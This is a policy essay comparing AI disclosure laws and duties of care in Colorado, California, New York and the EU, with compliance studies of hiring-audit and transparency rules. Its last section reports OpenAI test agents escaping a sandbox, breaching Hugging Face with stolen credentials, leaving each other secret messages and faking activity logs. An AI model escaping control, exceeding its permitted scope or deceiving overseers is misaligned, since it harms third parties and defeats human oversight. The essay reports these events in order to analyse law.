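According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), sponsors introduced the bill on May 1. The House passed it 57 to 6, and the Senate gave it final approval 34 to 1, eleven days after it was introduced. Like the Truth in Lending Act, it had very few opponents in the legislature.

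In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), the privacy group EPIC objects that the amending bill removed important safety and testing requirements and exempted many of the businesses most likely to use the software it regulates.

The federal government was also pressing Colorado. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that criticized the 2024 law as "excessive State regulation" and told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws at odds with federal policy. A lawsuit by xAI four months later gave the Justice Department an opportunity to do so.

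### What xAI's lawsuit did

xAI asked a federal court on April 9, 2026 to block the 2024 law. Its complaint made six constitutional claims, mostly about free speech and equal protection, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). The company argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", and that a duty to prevent discriminatory results would force it to change its training data and its instructions to the model to suit the state's views.

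xAI also objected to an exception in the law's definition of discrimination that would have allowed companies to use AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations*, xAI argued that this was viewpoint discrimination because the law penalized some unequal results and permitted others. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side.

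No court has ruled on these arguments. With a new bill likely, xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser jointly asked for a pause, which the magistrate judge granted on April 27 in *Minute Order* (Chung, 2026). The order bars the attorney general from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement that legislators enacted in the same session, for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI has until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules to make that request.

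The pause therefore applies to the disclosure law too. If the state adopts its rules on December 28, xAI could wait until January 25, 2027 to file, and the court might take months to decide. Unless someone changes the order, the attorney general could not penalize a company that posted no notices during that time.

Polis had published his framework before xAI sued, so the lawsuit probably hastened the repeal more than it caused it. EPIC notes that the new law removes many of the disputed provisions and may leave the court with little or nothing to decide.

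### Rules still in draft

Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. The Colorado Attorney General's Office (2026) filed a first draft on August 11, released a revised draft on October 6, and took comments until October 26.

The rules could make the disclosures much more useful. Under the October draft, an applicant who asks for her data would get the score or rank that the software gave her. The employer would also have to name its data sources, including the specific data broker or social media company. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that people could use the scores to work out how a proprietary model operates, and that large companies cannot trace every source. The Chamber wants at least twelve months to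 comply after the state publishes the final rules. The attorney general's office has offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first.

EPIC and two other advocacy groups have the opposite complaint. They call the draft a positive step but argue that it would still let deployers avoid responsibility for the harm they cause.

A single score would not tell the rejected applicant whether the software is biased. But a lawyer or journalist who collected several hundred scores could compare women's with men's, so the rule might be more useful to intermediaries like these than to individual applicants.

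### The duty that remains

Colorado's Anti-Discrimination Act and federal employment law still apply to hiring software, and an employer cannot excuse discrimination by blaming the software. The 2026 law strengthens these older duties in one respect, since a developer can share liability under state discrimination law if the employer used the tool as intended. Fault is divided according to each company's responsibility. The Colorado General Assembly also voided any contract term that shifts the cost of one company's own discrimination to the other.

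Ogletree Deakins advises employers to keep running the bias audits that Colorado's 2024 law required, although the state has dropped the requirement. Some will, but an employer that doesn't want to create evidence for a plaintiff can now skip them.

The disclosures complement discrimination law, because some applicants will at least learn that software played a part and who made it. But they do not replace the repealed duty to look for bias.

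Enforcement will be lenient. Until 2030, a company that breaks the law normally gets 60 days to correct the violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office brought and how many companies failed to correct violations in time. These reports will show how well companies obey the law, but not whether their software discriminates less.

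California's privacy rules on automated decisions, which also take effect on January 1, 2027, give employers a reason to test their tools without requiring them to. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that the rules apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, so an employer can avoid them by having a trained recruiter properly review each result. Otherwise, the employer must let people opt out or appeal to a person with power to change the decision. A hiring tool is exempt if the employer uses it only to assess ability to do the job and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that wants to rely on this exemption therefore needs to know how its tool scores women and men.

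### The duty California vetoed

Laws on frontier models address larger and less familiar dangers. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes identify these developers by the computing power used to train their models and often by their revenue.

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed a duty of care on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed such a risk and required them to be able to shut a model down completely.

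Under the bill, courts deciding whether a developer had taken enough care could consider how good its safety plan was, whether it had followed the plan, and how the plan compared with those of companies with similar models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $20 million for a model that took $200 million of computing.

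Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models by their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings. He said smaller, specialized models might prove as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He objected more to the bill's choice of models than to its duty of reasonable care. Yet Senate Bill 53, which he signed a year later, uses the same computing threshold and omits that duty.

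### How SB 53 combines disclosure with a duty

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main requirement is that every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue write, publish and comply with a *safety framework*, a document on how the developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models.

SB 53 combines disclosure with duty because it requires developers to follow the safety practices they describe. A pure disclosure law would penalize a developer only for hiding its practices or lying about them. Under SB 53, a developer also breaks the law if it describes a practice honestly and then fails to follow it, although the developer decides what the practice is.

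Suppose one company's framework promises that outside experts will test every new model before release, and another's promises only to consider outside testing. Both then release a model without outside testing. Only the first company has broken the law, provided the second gave the idea some thought. A cautious lawyer will therefore recommend the second wording. SB 53 limits this problem by listing subjects that every framework must cover, though a company can still make weak commitments on them. These subjects include how the developer sets its danger thresholds, what it does when a model reaches them, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally.

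Only a *catastrophic risk* counts, meaning a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing something on a short list, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

Several of the law's other requirements are disclosures. A large developer releasing a new frontier model must publish a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and of any outside evaluators' role. It must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks. The law also protects certain employees who report dangers. Grossman thought a ban on lying was enough when buyers could check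 a seller's claims, but few outsiders can check how a developer tests its models.

Frontier developers must also report every *critical safety incident* to the authorities within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as any loss of control of a model or theft of its weights (the numbers that make a trained model work) that injures or kills someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A loss of control that injures nobody may fall outside all of these categories.

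The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. For the smallest company that the framework rule covers, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue.

### New York and the European Union

New York followed much the same path. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and the amendments replaced the prohibition with requirements close to California's. Developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework from January 1, 2027. They will have only 72 hours to report an incident, a shorter deadline than California's, and a dedicated office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

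The EU's AI Act goes further. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. This is a risk-management duty, because a provider that published all the dangers but did nothing about them would be in breach.

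| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard for managing risk | Reasonable care | The developer's own framework | The developer's own framework | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Who can find the standard itself too low | Courts | Nobody, if the framework covers the required subjects | Nobody, on the same condition | The European Commission |
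| Main audience for safety documents | Attorney general and public | Public | Public | The Commission |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In practice, the EU's approach is closer to California's than the table suggests. Most leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the act. Under the code, each company writes its own framework and decides which level of risk is acceptable. But the Commission can disagree with that decision, and since August 2026 it has been able to evaluate a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and, as a last resort, take the model off the European market. California's attorney general can enforce a developer's commitments but cannot require stronger ones.

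The EU also makes less information public. The Commission receives a company's full framework, while the public may see only a summary. This protects commercial and security secrets but leaves journalists and researchers with less information if the Commission does not act.

### The case for disclosure first

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to advise on what should come next. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025, took no position on particular bills. It argued that outsiders know too little about how developers obtain data, test models, protect them and track their effects after release, and that better information would let the state base later rules on evidence. Under the motto "trust but verify", it also supported outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and an incident reporting system, rather than relying on companies' own statements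 alone.

One of its cautionary examples is the tobacco industry, which knew from its own research that smoking was deadly and kept that from the public for decades. The example supports disclosure, but it also shows that duties can lead to disclosure. Millions of pages of the industry's internal documents became public because American states sued the companies and courts ordered them to hand the pages over.

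If officials don't know which tests reveal dangerous abilities, a law that prescribes particular tests may waste money or miss the danger. But a general duty of care or a planning duty doesn't require officials to know this, because both leave the company to find the precautions. Lack of evidence is therefore a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a much weaker one against duties.

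Gathering evidence first also makes sense only if somebody uses it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish a yearly summary of incident reports from 2027, and another state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions. The law sets no deadline for legislators to decide whether disclosure has been enough. They faced that question earlier than most had expected because of the AI incidents of 2026.

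### The case against half measures

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2023 that transparency requirements, efforts to reduce bias and ethical principles are all "half measures". He and three coauthors, including Neil Richards, developed the argument in *Against AI Half Measures*. They accept that such measures are useful but object that lawmakers stop there, partly because companies can adopt all of them without changing how they make money.

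Hartzog's example of facial recognition shows why duties matter as well as disclosure. If a company discloses exactly how its system works and makes it equally accurate for everyone, the system becomes better at tracking people, and the disclosure doesn't make them any safer. Hartzog and his coauthors want lawmakers to impose duties of loyalty and care, regulate the design of AI systems, and prohibit some uses.

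This argument is strongest where the danger is already well known, because more information can't add much. It applies less to frontier models, about which outsiders know too little. It also doesn't show that a partial measure is worse than nothing. SB 53's requirement to follow a published framework gives the state a new power, and critics can compare a weak framework with a competitor's stronger one.

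The danger is that disclosure requirements will replace duties of care. In Colorado, California and New York, legislatures first passed a duty or a ban on unreasonable risk, then settled for disclosure under pressure from governors and industry and, in Colorado, from the federal government. If disclosure laws usually led to duties, one would expect the opposite order. But three states are a small sample, and their disclosure laws are all recent. Illinois has already gone a step beyond California by requiring yearly outside audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

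### Free-speech limits on compelled disclosure

In the United States, a disclosure rule doesn't always survive a court challenge more easily than a duty of care, though legislators may expect it to. Every disclosure mandate compels someone to speak, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to restrict it.

Courts treat some disclosure mandates leniently. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisements, the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their own services, if the rule is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. For other mandates, the government usually has to show that it could not achieve an important goal with a rule that interferes less with speech. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), California had required pregnancy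 centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post notices that included information about state-funded abortions. The Court held that the requirement was probably unconstitutional because California had not met this test.

A notice that software will help to rank job applicants looks safe under *Zauderer* because it states a fact about how the employer makes decisions. Disclosures are more vulnerable when a company has to describe its own conduct in terms it disputes. A rule under the Dodd-Frank Act required some companies to state that their products had "not been found to be" free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A federal appeals court struck down that requirement because it made companies condemn their own products.

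Two decisions from 2024 are closer to AI. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court found that California probably could not constitutionally require social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation, because the requirement forced them to take positions on politically contested subjects. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court reached a similar result about a law that made online services write reports for the state assessing whether their designs might expose children to harmful content.

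The second case suggests that risk-management duties could also be challenged, since many of them depend on written assessments. Colorado's 2024 law required companies to assess the risk of algorithmic discrimination and to describe publicly how they managed it. xAI separately challenged the law's disclosure provisions as compelled speech. The 2026 law requires less opinion and more fact, which may make it easier to defend.

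xAI has had less success against a law that requires only disclosure. It sued California over a statute that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to block the statute while the case continues.

A duty of care has an advantage in these disputes because courts usually let governments regulate what businesses do, even if the rule incidentally affects speech. A requirement to test hiring software and correct its bias looks like ordinary regulation of hiring. If courts accepted xAI's claim that building a model is itself expression, a duty of care would lose much of that advantage. In the 2025 *Garcia* ruling, however, a federal judge was not prepared, at that early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech.

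SB 53's safety frameworks fall between plain fact and contested opinion. A developer must explain its approach to catastrophic risk, and it might argue, citing *X Corp.*, that people disagree about whether such risks are real. The state could reply that the developer chooses its own thresholds and words, and is describing the safety of its own product. A count of incidents, or the share of men and women that a hiring tool recommends, would be easier to defend as fact. Such figures also resemble the grades and violation counts that changed companies' behavior in the field studies.

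## Compliance studies of AI transparency laws

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use commercial hiring software to have it audited for bias and to publish the results. It was the first law anywhere to require such audits, and researchers have since counted how many employers comply. Other researchers have scored AI developers on their voluntary disclosures or read the training data summaries that California now requires.

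### What New York employers must publish

An employer that relies heavily on software to choose among applicants must have an independent auditor test the software every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the software. The auditor works out how often the software selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an *impact ratio*. If the logistics company's software passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. Under a rule of thumb called the *four-fifths rule*, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

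Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the software without breaking this law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it. The city's law requires more than Colorado's 2026 law because employers have to measure bias, but it leaves applicants and their lawyers to act on the results.

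### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers in October and November 2023, looking for audit reports and notices. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 had posted a notice.

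The documents were hard to find even where they existed. Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and only 31% of the documents they thought might be audits were audits. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of its partners, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use the disclosures the law requires. However, the students did not apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

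### Why a missing audit proves nothing

Nobody knows how many of the 391 employers the law covers, so 18 out of 391 can't be read as a compliance rate of 5%. The law applies only if the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a recruiter's. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different obligations, depending on what their recruiters do with the scores. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and one lawyer told Law360 that employers can "unilaterally opt out" by deciding that it doesn't.

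If the logistics company's website has no audit, the company may not use such software, or may believe that its recruiters make the real decisions. It may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have put the audit somewhere obscure. It may also be hiding the audit. Only some of these explanations involve breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell them apart. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*. The 18 audits would mean 90% compliance if 20 of the 391 employers used software that the law covers, but only 6% if 300 did.

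Consumer Reports emailed the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them, which didn't settle the matter. The city has a similar problem because it relies on its own departments to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

A duty of care that covered only the same software would have the same loophole. A regulator could close it by inspecting how companies use their software, but Local Law 144 gave the city's enforcement agency no power to start such investigations on its own.

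### What the published audits contain

Nearly all the results that Wright and colleagues found looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Before the students began their search, one employer had taken down an audit that showed low ratios for two groups.

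Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers hide bad audits, but employers have a strong reason to. The maximum fine is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Suppose publishing a bad ratio would add ten percentage points to the chance of a discrimination case costing $10 million. Publishing would then add $1 million in expected costs, so the company would save money by hiding the audit even if it paid the maximum fine all year. Discrimination law therefore gives companies a reason to break the disclosure law as well as to fix biased software.

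Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) conducted a longer search for *Auditing the Audits*, taking hundreds of hours over about 18 months. They found 116 audits, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500. In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to include it in the 53%.

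The ratios themselves may be wrong, because in 83% of audits the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the logistics company's software passes 50% of men and 45 of the 100 applicants known to be women, for a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 40 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 out of 140, or 32%, and the ratio would drop to 0.64. If all 40 were women and it passed them, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for every audit that gave enough information, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. They accept that the worst case is unlikely, and when they assumed that the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

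Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and at least one auditor produced the scores with a random number generator. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same software, so a company can post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. The audits are also hard to compare. More than half reported a ratio above 1, which should be impossible when each group's rate is divided by the highest group's rate.

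### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the findings. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 possible violations. City staff had not used the department's enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

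The department waited for complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department, so a lack of complaints was weak evidence that employers were obeying the law. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and asking for demonstrations of their software where appropriate. Better enforcement would help, but an office that missed these errors in public documents would probably have struggled to enforce a duty of care too.

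### Scoring AI developers

Researchers who choose which companies to study don't need a law to define who is covered. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 foundation model developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they make public. Seven companies submitted reports on themselves, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then object or disclose more, and their scores rose by almost ten points on average.

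| Part of the index | Examples of what it covers | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the model | Training data, computing power, paid data workers | 34 | 9.2 |
| The model itself | Abilities, risk tests, safeguards | 30 | 13.8 |
| Use after release | Number of users, misuse reports, usage rules | 36 | 17.8 |

Developers disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. Mistral and Midjourney scored zero on the 34 indicators about building the model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so readers can't tell whether the test questions were in the training data. Companies that let anyone download their models often disclose just as little about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open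 Source AI* (2026) checked 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires.

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the latest change as a decline in transparency, but the test also became harder. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were completely new. For example, developers earned a point in earlier editions for any clear description of several of a model's abilities, while in 2025 they had to state which abilities they had specifically trained for. Much of the rise in 2024 also came from a new method that let companies earn points by publishing information in reports to the researchers.

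Some companies became less transparent. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still had one of the three highest transparency scores.

Unraveling, in which companies disclose because silence looks like bad news, hasn't pushed every developer to be open. Transparency scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these five companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little to gain from a high one. The three top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Their scores may be higher because business customers ask harder questions than consumers do, but three companies are too few to establish this.

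A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. For one indicator, a developer earns a point by testing for risks before release and publishing the results, whether they are alarming or reassuring.

Wan and colleagues also built an AI agent to search for information about the six companies that had not submitted reports. For five of them, the agent found relevant material that the human team had missed on more indicators than the team found material that the agent had missed. People still had to check the agent's findings, but with such tools, journalists and watchdogs may need much less time to review thousands of pages of disclosures.

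### Summaries of training data

California's Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, the subject they are most reluctant to discuss. The summary must cover where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

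The bill originally called for "a description" of the data. After industry objections, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and allowed rough ranges in place of exact amounts. They also limited the bill to generative AI, although the California Labor Federation had supported it partly out of concern about software that evaluates workers. The law therefore probably doesn't cover a program that only ranks job applicants.

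Shen and colleagues read the first filings. OpenAI posted a short document that lists broad categories, such as public data, data from partners and users, and synthetic data. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every item in the law, while xAI sued instead.

The EU asks for similar information in a standard form. In July 2025, the European Commission published a template for companies to report, for instance, which of their own services supplied user data and which AI models produced synthetic data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) proposes grading each answer for clarity, completeness and comprehension, though a clear and complete answer can still be false. The standard form makes this grading much easier and would let readers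 compare two companies' answers.

### The three gaps in practice

Shen and colleagues argue that training-data laws require companies to disclose the wrong information, don't provide for verifying it, and give companies little reason to change. The filings support the first criticism well. A novelist who wants to know whether a company used her book needs a way to search the training data for it, and no current policy requires one. Google states in its filing that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright", which would be true whether or not they included her book.

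Vague admissions like this are also the safest thing for a company to write. Shen and colleagues describe how food companies listed sesame as an ingredient more often after a law made them disclose it as an allergen, because they were less likely to face a penalty for reporting too much. In its lawsuit, xAI, which wants less disclosure, similarly complains that California never explained how the summaries would help consumers, and critics who want more disclosure agree.

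Assembly Bill 2013 is especially weak on checking compliance. It names no agency to enforce it, so the attorney general would probably have to rely on California's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens could sue only if the failure to disclose had cost them money. Candid disclosure could cost a developer far more. Anthropic, for example, paid $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case. The EU can impose much larger fines, but it too would usually need access to the training data to verify a developer's summary. Testing the finished model won't settle the question, because a model can learn from a document without ever repeating it and can produce a passage that was never in its training data.

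The third criticism, that publication changes little, is an inference from older disclosure laws, not a measured result. It is plausible for training data because customers have few alternatives. If every good model was trained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect, a customer who objects to that practice can't switch to a good one trained differently. A company could also reclassify sensitive data instead of using less of it.

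### Whether anything else changed

None of these studies measured whether a disclosure law reduced harm. Wright and colleagues say the design of Local Law 144 makes it impossible to know whether discrimination has decreased, increased or just become harder to monitor. Their closest evidence of changed conduct came from one employer, which said it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but avoids them for New York jobs to comply with the law. This helps its New York applicants only if its recruiters are fairer than the software.

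Gerchick and colleagues tried to follow audits over time. They found 2024 successors for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, but some seemed to reuse data from the same period, and without version numbers it was hard to tell whether the software had changed. An improved ratio could mean that the vendor had removed a bias or that different people had applied.

The transparency index led companies to publish more. In 2024, they released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, but the index doesn't track whether their products became safer. The sales-call experiment with chatbots linked an AI disclosure to a sharp drop in purchases, but it tested a notice that researchers had designed and didn't measure harm.

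Studies of published documents can show whether a document exists, how detailed it is and whether readers can compare it with others. They can't resolve disputes about what a company did, such as the one over OpenAI's compliance with SB 53. They also can't replace a comparison of covered and uncovered companies like the one in the mine-safety study. To make that comparison for hiring in New York, researchers would first need a list of the employers that Local Law 144 covers, which the law doesn't require anyone to keep.

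## The 2026 AI incidents as a test of California's law

SB 53 had been in force for about six months when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. According to the state office that receives incident reports, the law did not require OpenAI to report the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI under older laws that apply to every kind of business.

### How the attack became public

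KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the attack began during a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. For the test, OpenAI switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. It ran the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only link to the outside was an internal service that fetched software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, then moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. From there they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, partly by using stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack another company.

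About 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test, so this was third-party harm. It is hard to think of a document OpenAI could have published that would have let Hugging Face avoid that harm.

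Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models were responsible. It later let outside investigators examine part of the incident, on terms that kept them from judging its safeguards or its response. Everything the public learned that summer came from Hugging Face, OpenAI, reporters, or investigators whom OpenAI had chosen to admit. KQED notes that California requires a hacked company to disclose a data breach, but no law required OpenAI to disclose anything to the public.

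In July, KQED also warned that other developers that had stayed silent, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, might have had models escape. Meta disclosed a similar incident soon afterward.

### Why SB 53 did not require a report

At a legislative hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), explains most of his answer. It defines four kinds of critical safety incident.

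| Kind of incident | What the definition also requires | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | Death or bodily injury | No reported injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported damage near this scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no reported injury |
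| A model deceives its developer to get around controls | Materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit the deception | Arguable |

The attack closely matched the conduct that legislators feared when they wrote SB 53. The law's list of ways a model could cause a catastrophe includes carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evading its developer's control, and OpenAI's agents did both. But the second kind of incident also requires catastrophic harm. Even if the agents had done $900 million in damage without injuring anyone, the first three definitions would not have covered the attack.

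Only the fourth definition can apply before anyone is harmed. It excludes only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, so the exclusion does not cover it, contrary to KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of safety evaluation. Mission Local reports that the evaluator METR found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deceiving the developer. California would still have had to show that the deception demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk, which OpenAI could dispute. No court has interpreted the definition, and Snow spoke about two weeks before METR's report came out.

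Even a report to the state would not have informed the public. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state's yearly summaries will contain only anonymized totals. The Office of Emergency Services can review a report and pass it to legislators or other agencies, but SB 53 doesn't let it order a developer to repair a sandbox.

According to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May. If SB 53 had covered escapes that injured nobody, the state might have learned of the problem weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The case is therefore better evidence against the law's high thresholds than against incident reporting in general.

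But lower thresholds would not help with escapes that a developer fails to notice. The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, and OpenAI has said it learned it had lost control of these agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The worse a company monitors its tests, the fewer incidents it will have to report. To make reporting reliable, a law would also have to require monitoring, which is a risk-management duty.

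California's legislature seems to have recognized that disclosure would not be enough. It wrote in the findings at the start of SB 53 that safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks. Cal OES repeats this sentence on its reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, but the findings create no obligation.

### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

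On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Governor Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor them for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get around a developer's internal controls.

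These would be duties to monitor and secure models, and a developer could not meet them by publishing an honest statement that it does neither. They go further than the August 3 request from Hugging Face's chief executive, who wanted the law to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Within weeks of the attack, a company that SB 53 regulates was asking for the kind of rule that law mostly leaves out.

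OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face attack because the agents reached customers' data, but it might not cover every attack on a third party. Reuters has linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and such an attack may not threaten anyone's confidential information.

OpenAI also had its own reasons to ask for the changes, since a company that has already decided to improve its monitoring loses little if the law requires the same of its competitors. A Business Insider journalist gave a more cynical explanation, that OpenAI could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and take credit for slowing them down. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that supports AI safety laws, found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the proposal, because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its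 release. The legislative session had only days left, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

### Whether OpenAI followed its own framework

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI several times of violating its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. OpenAI denies the accusations.

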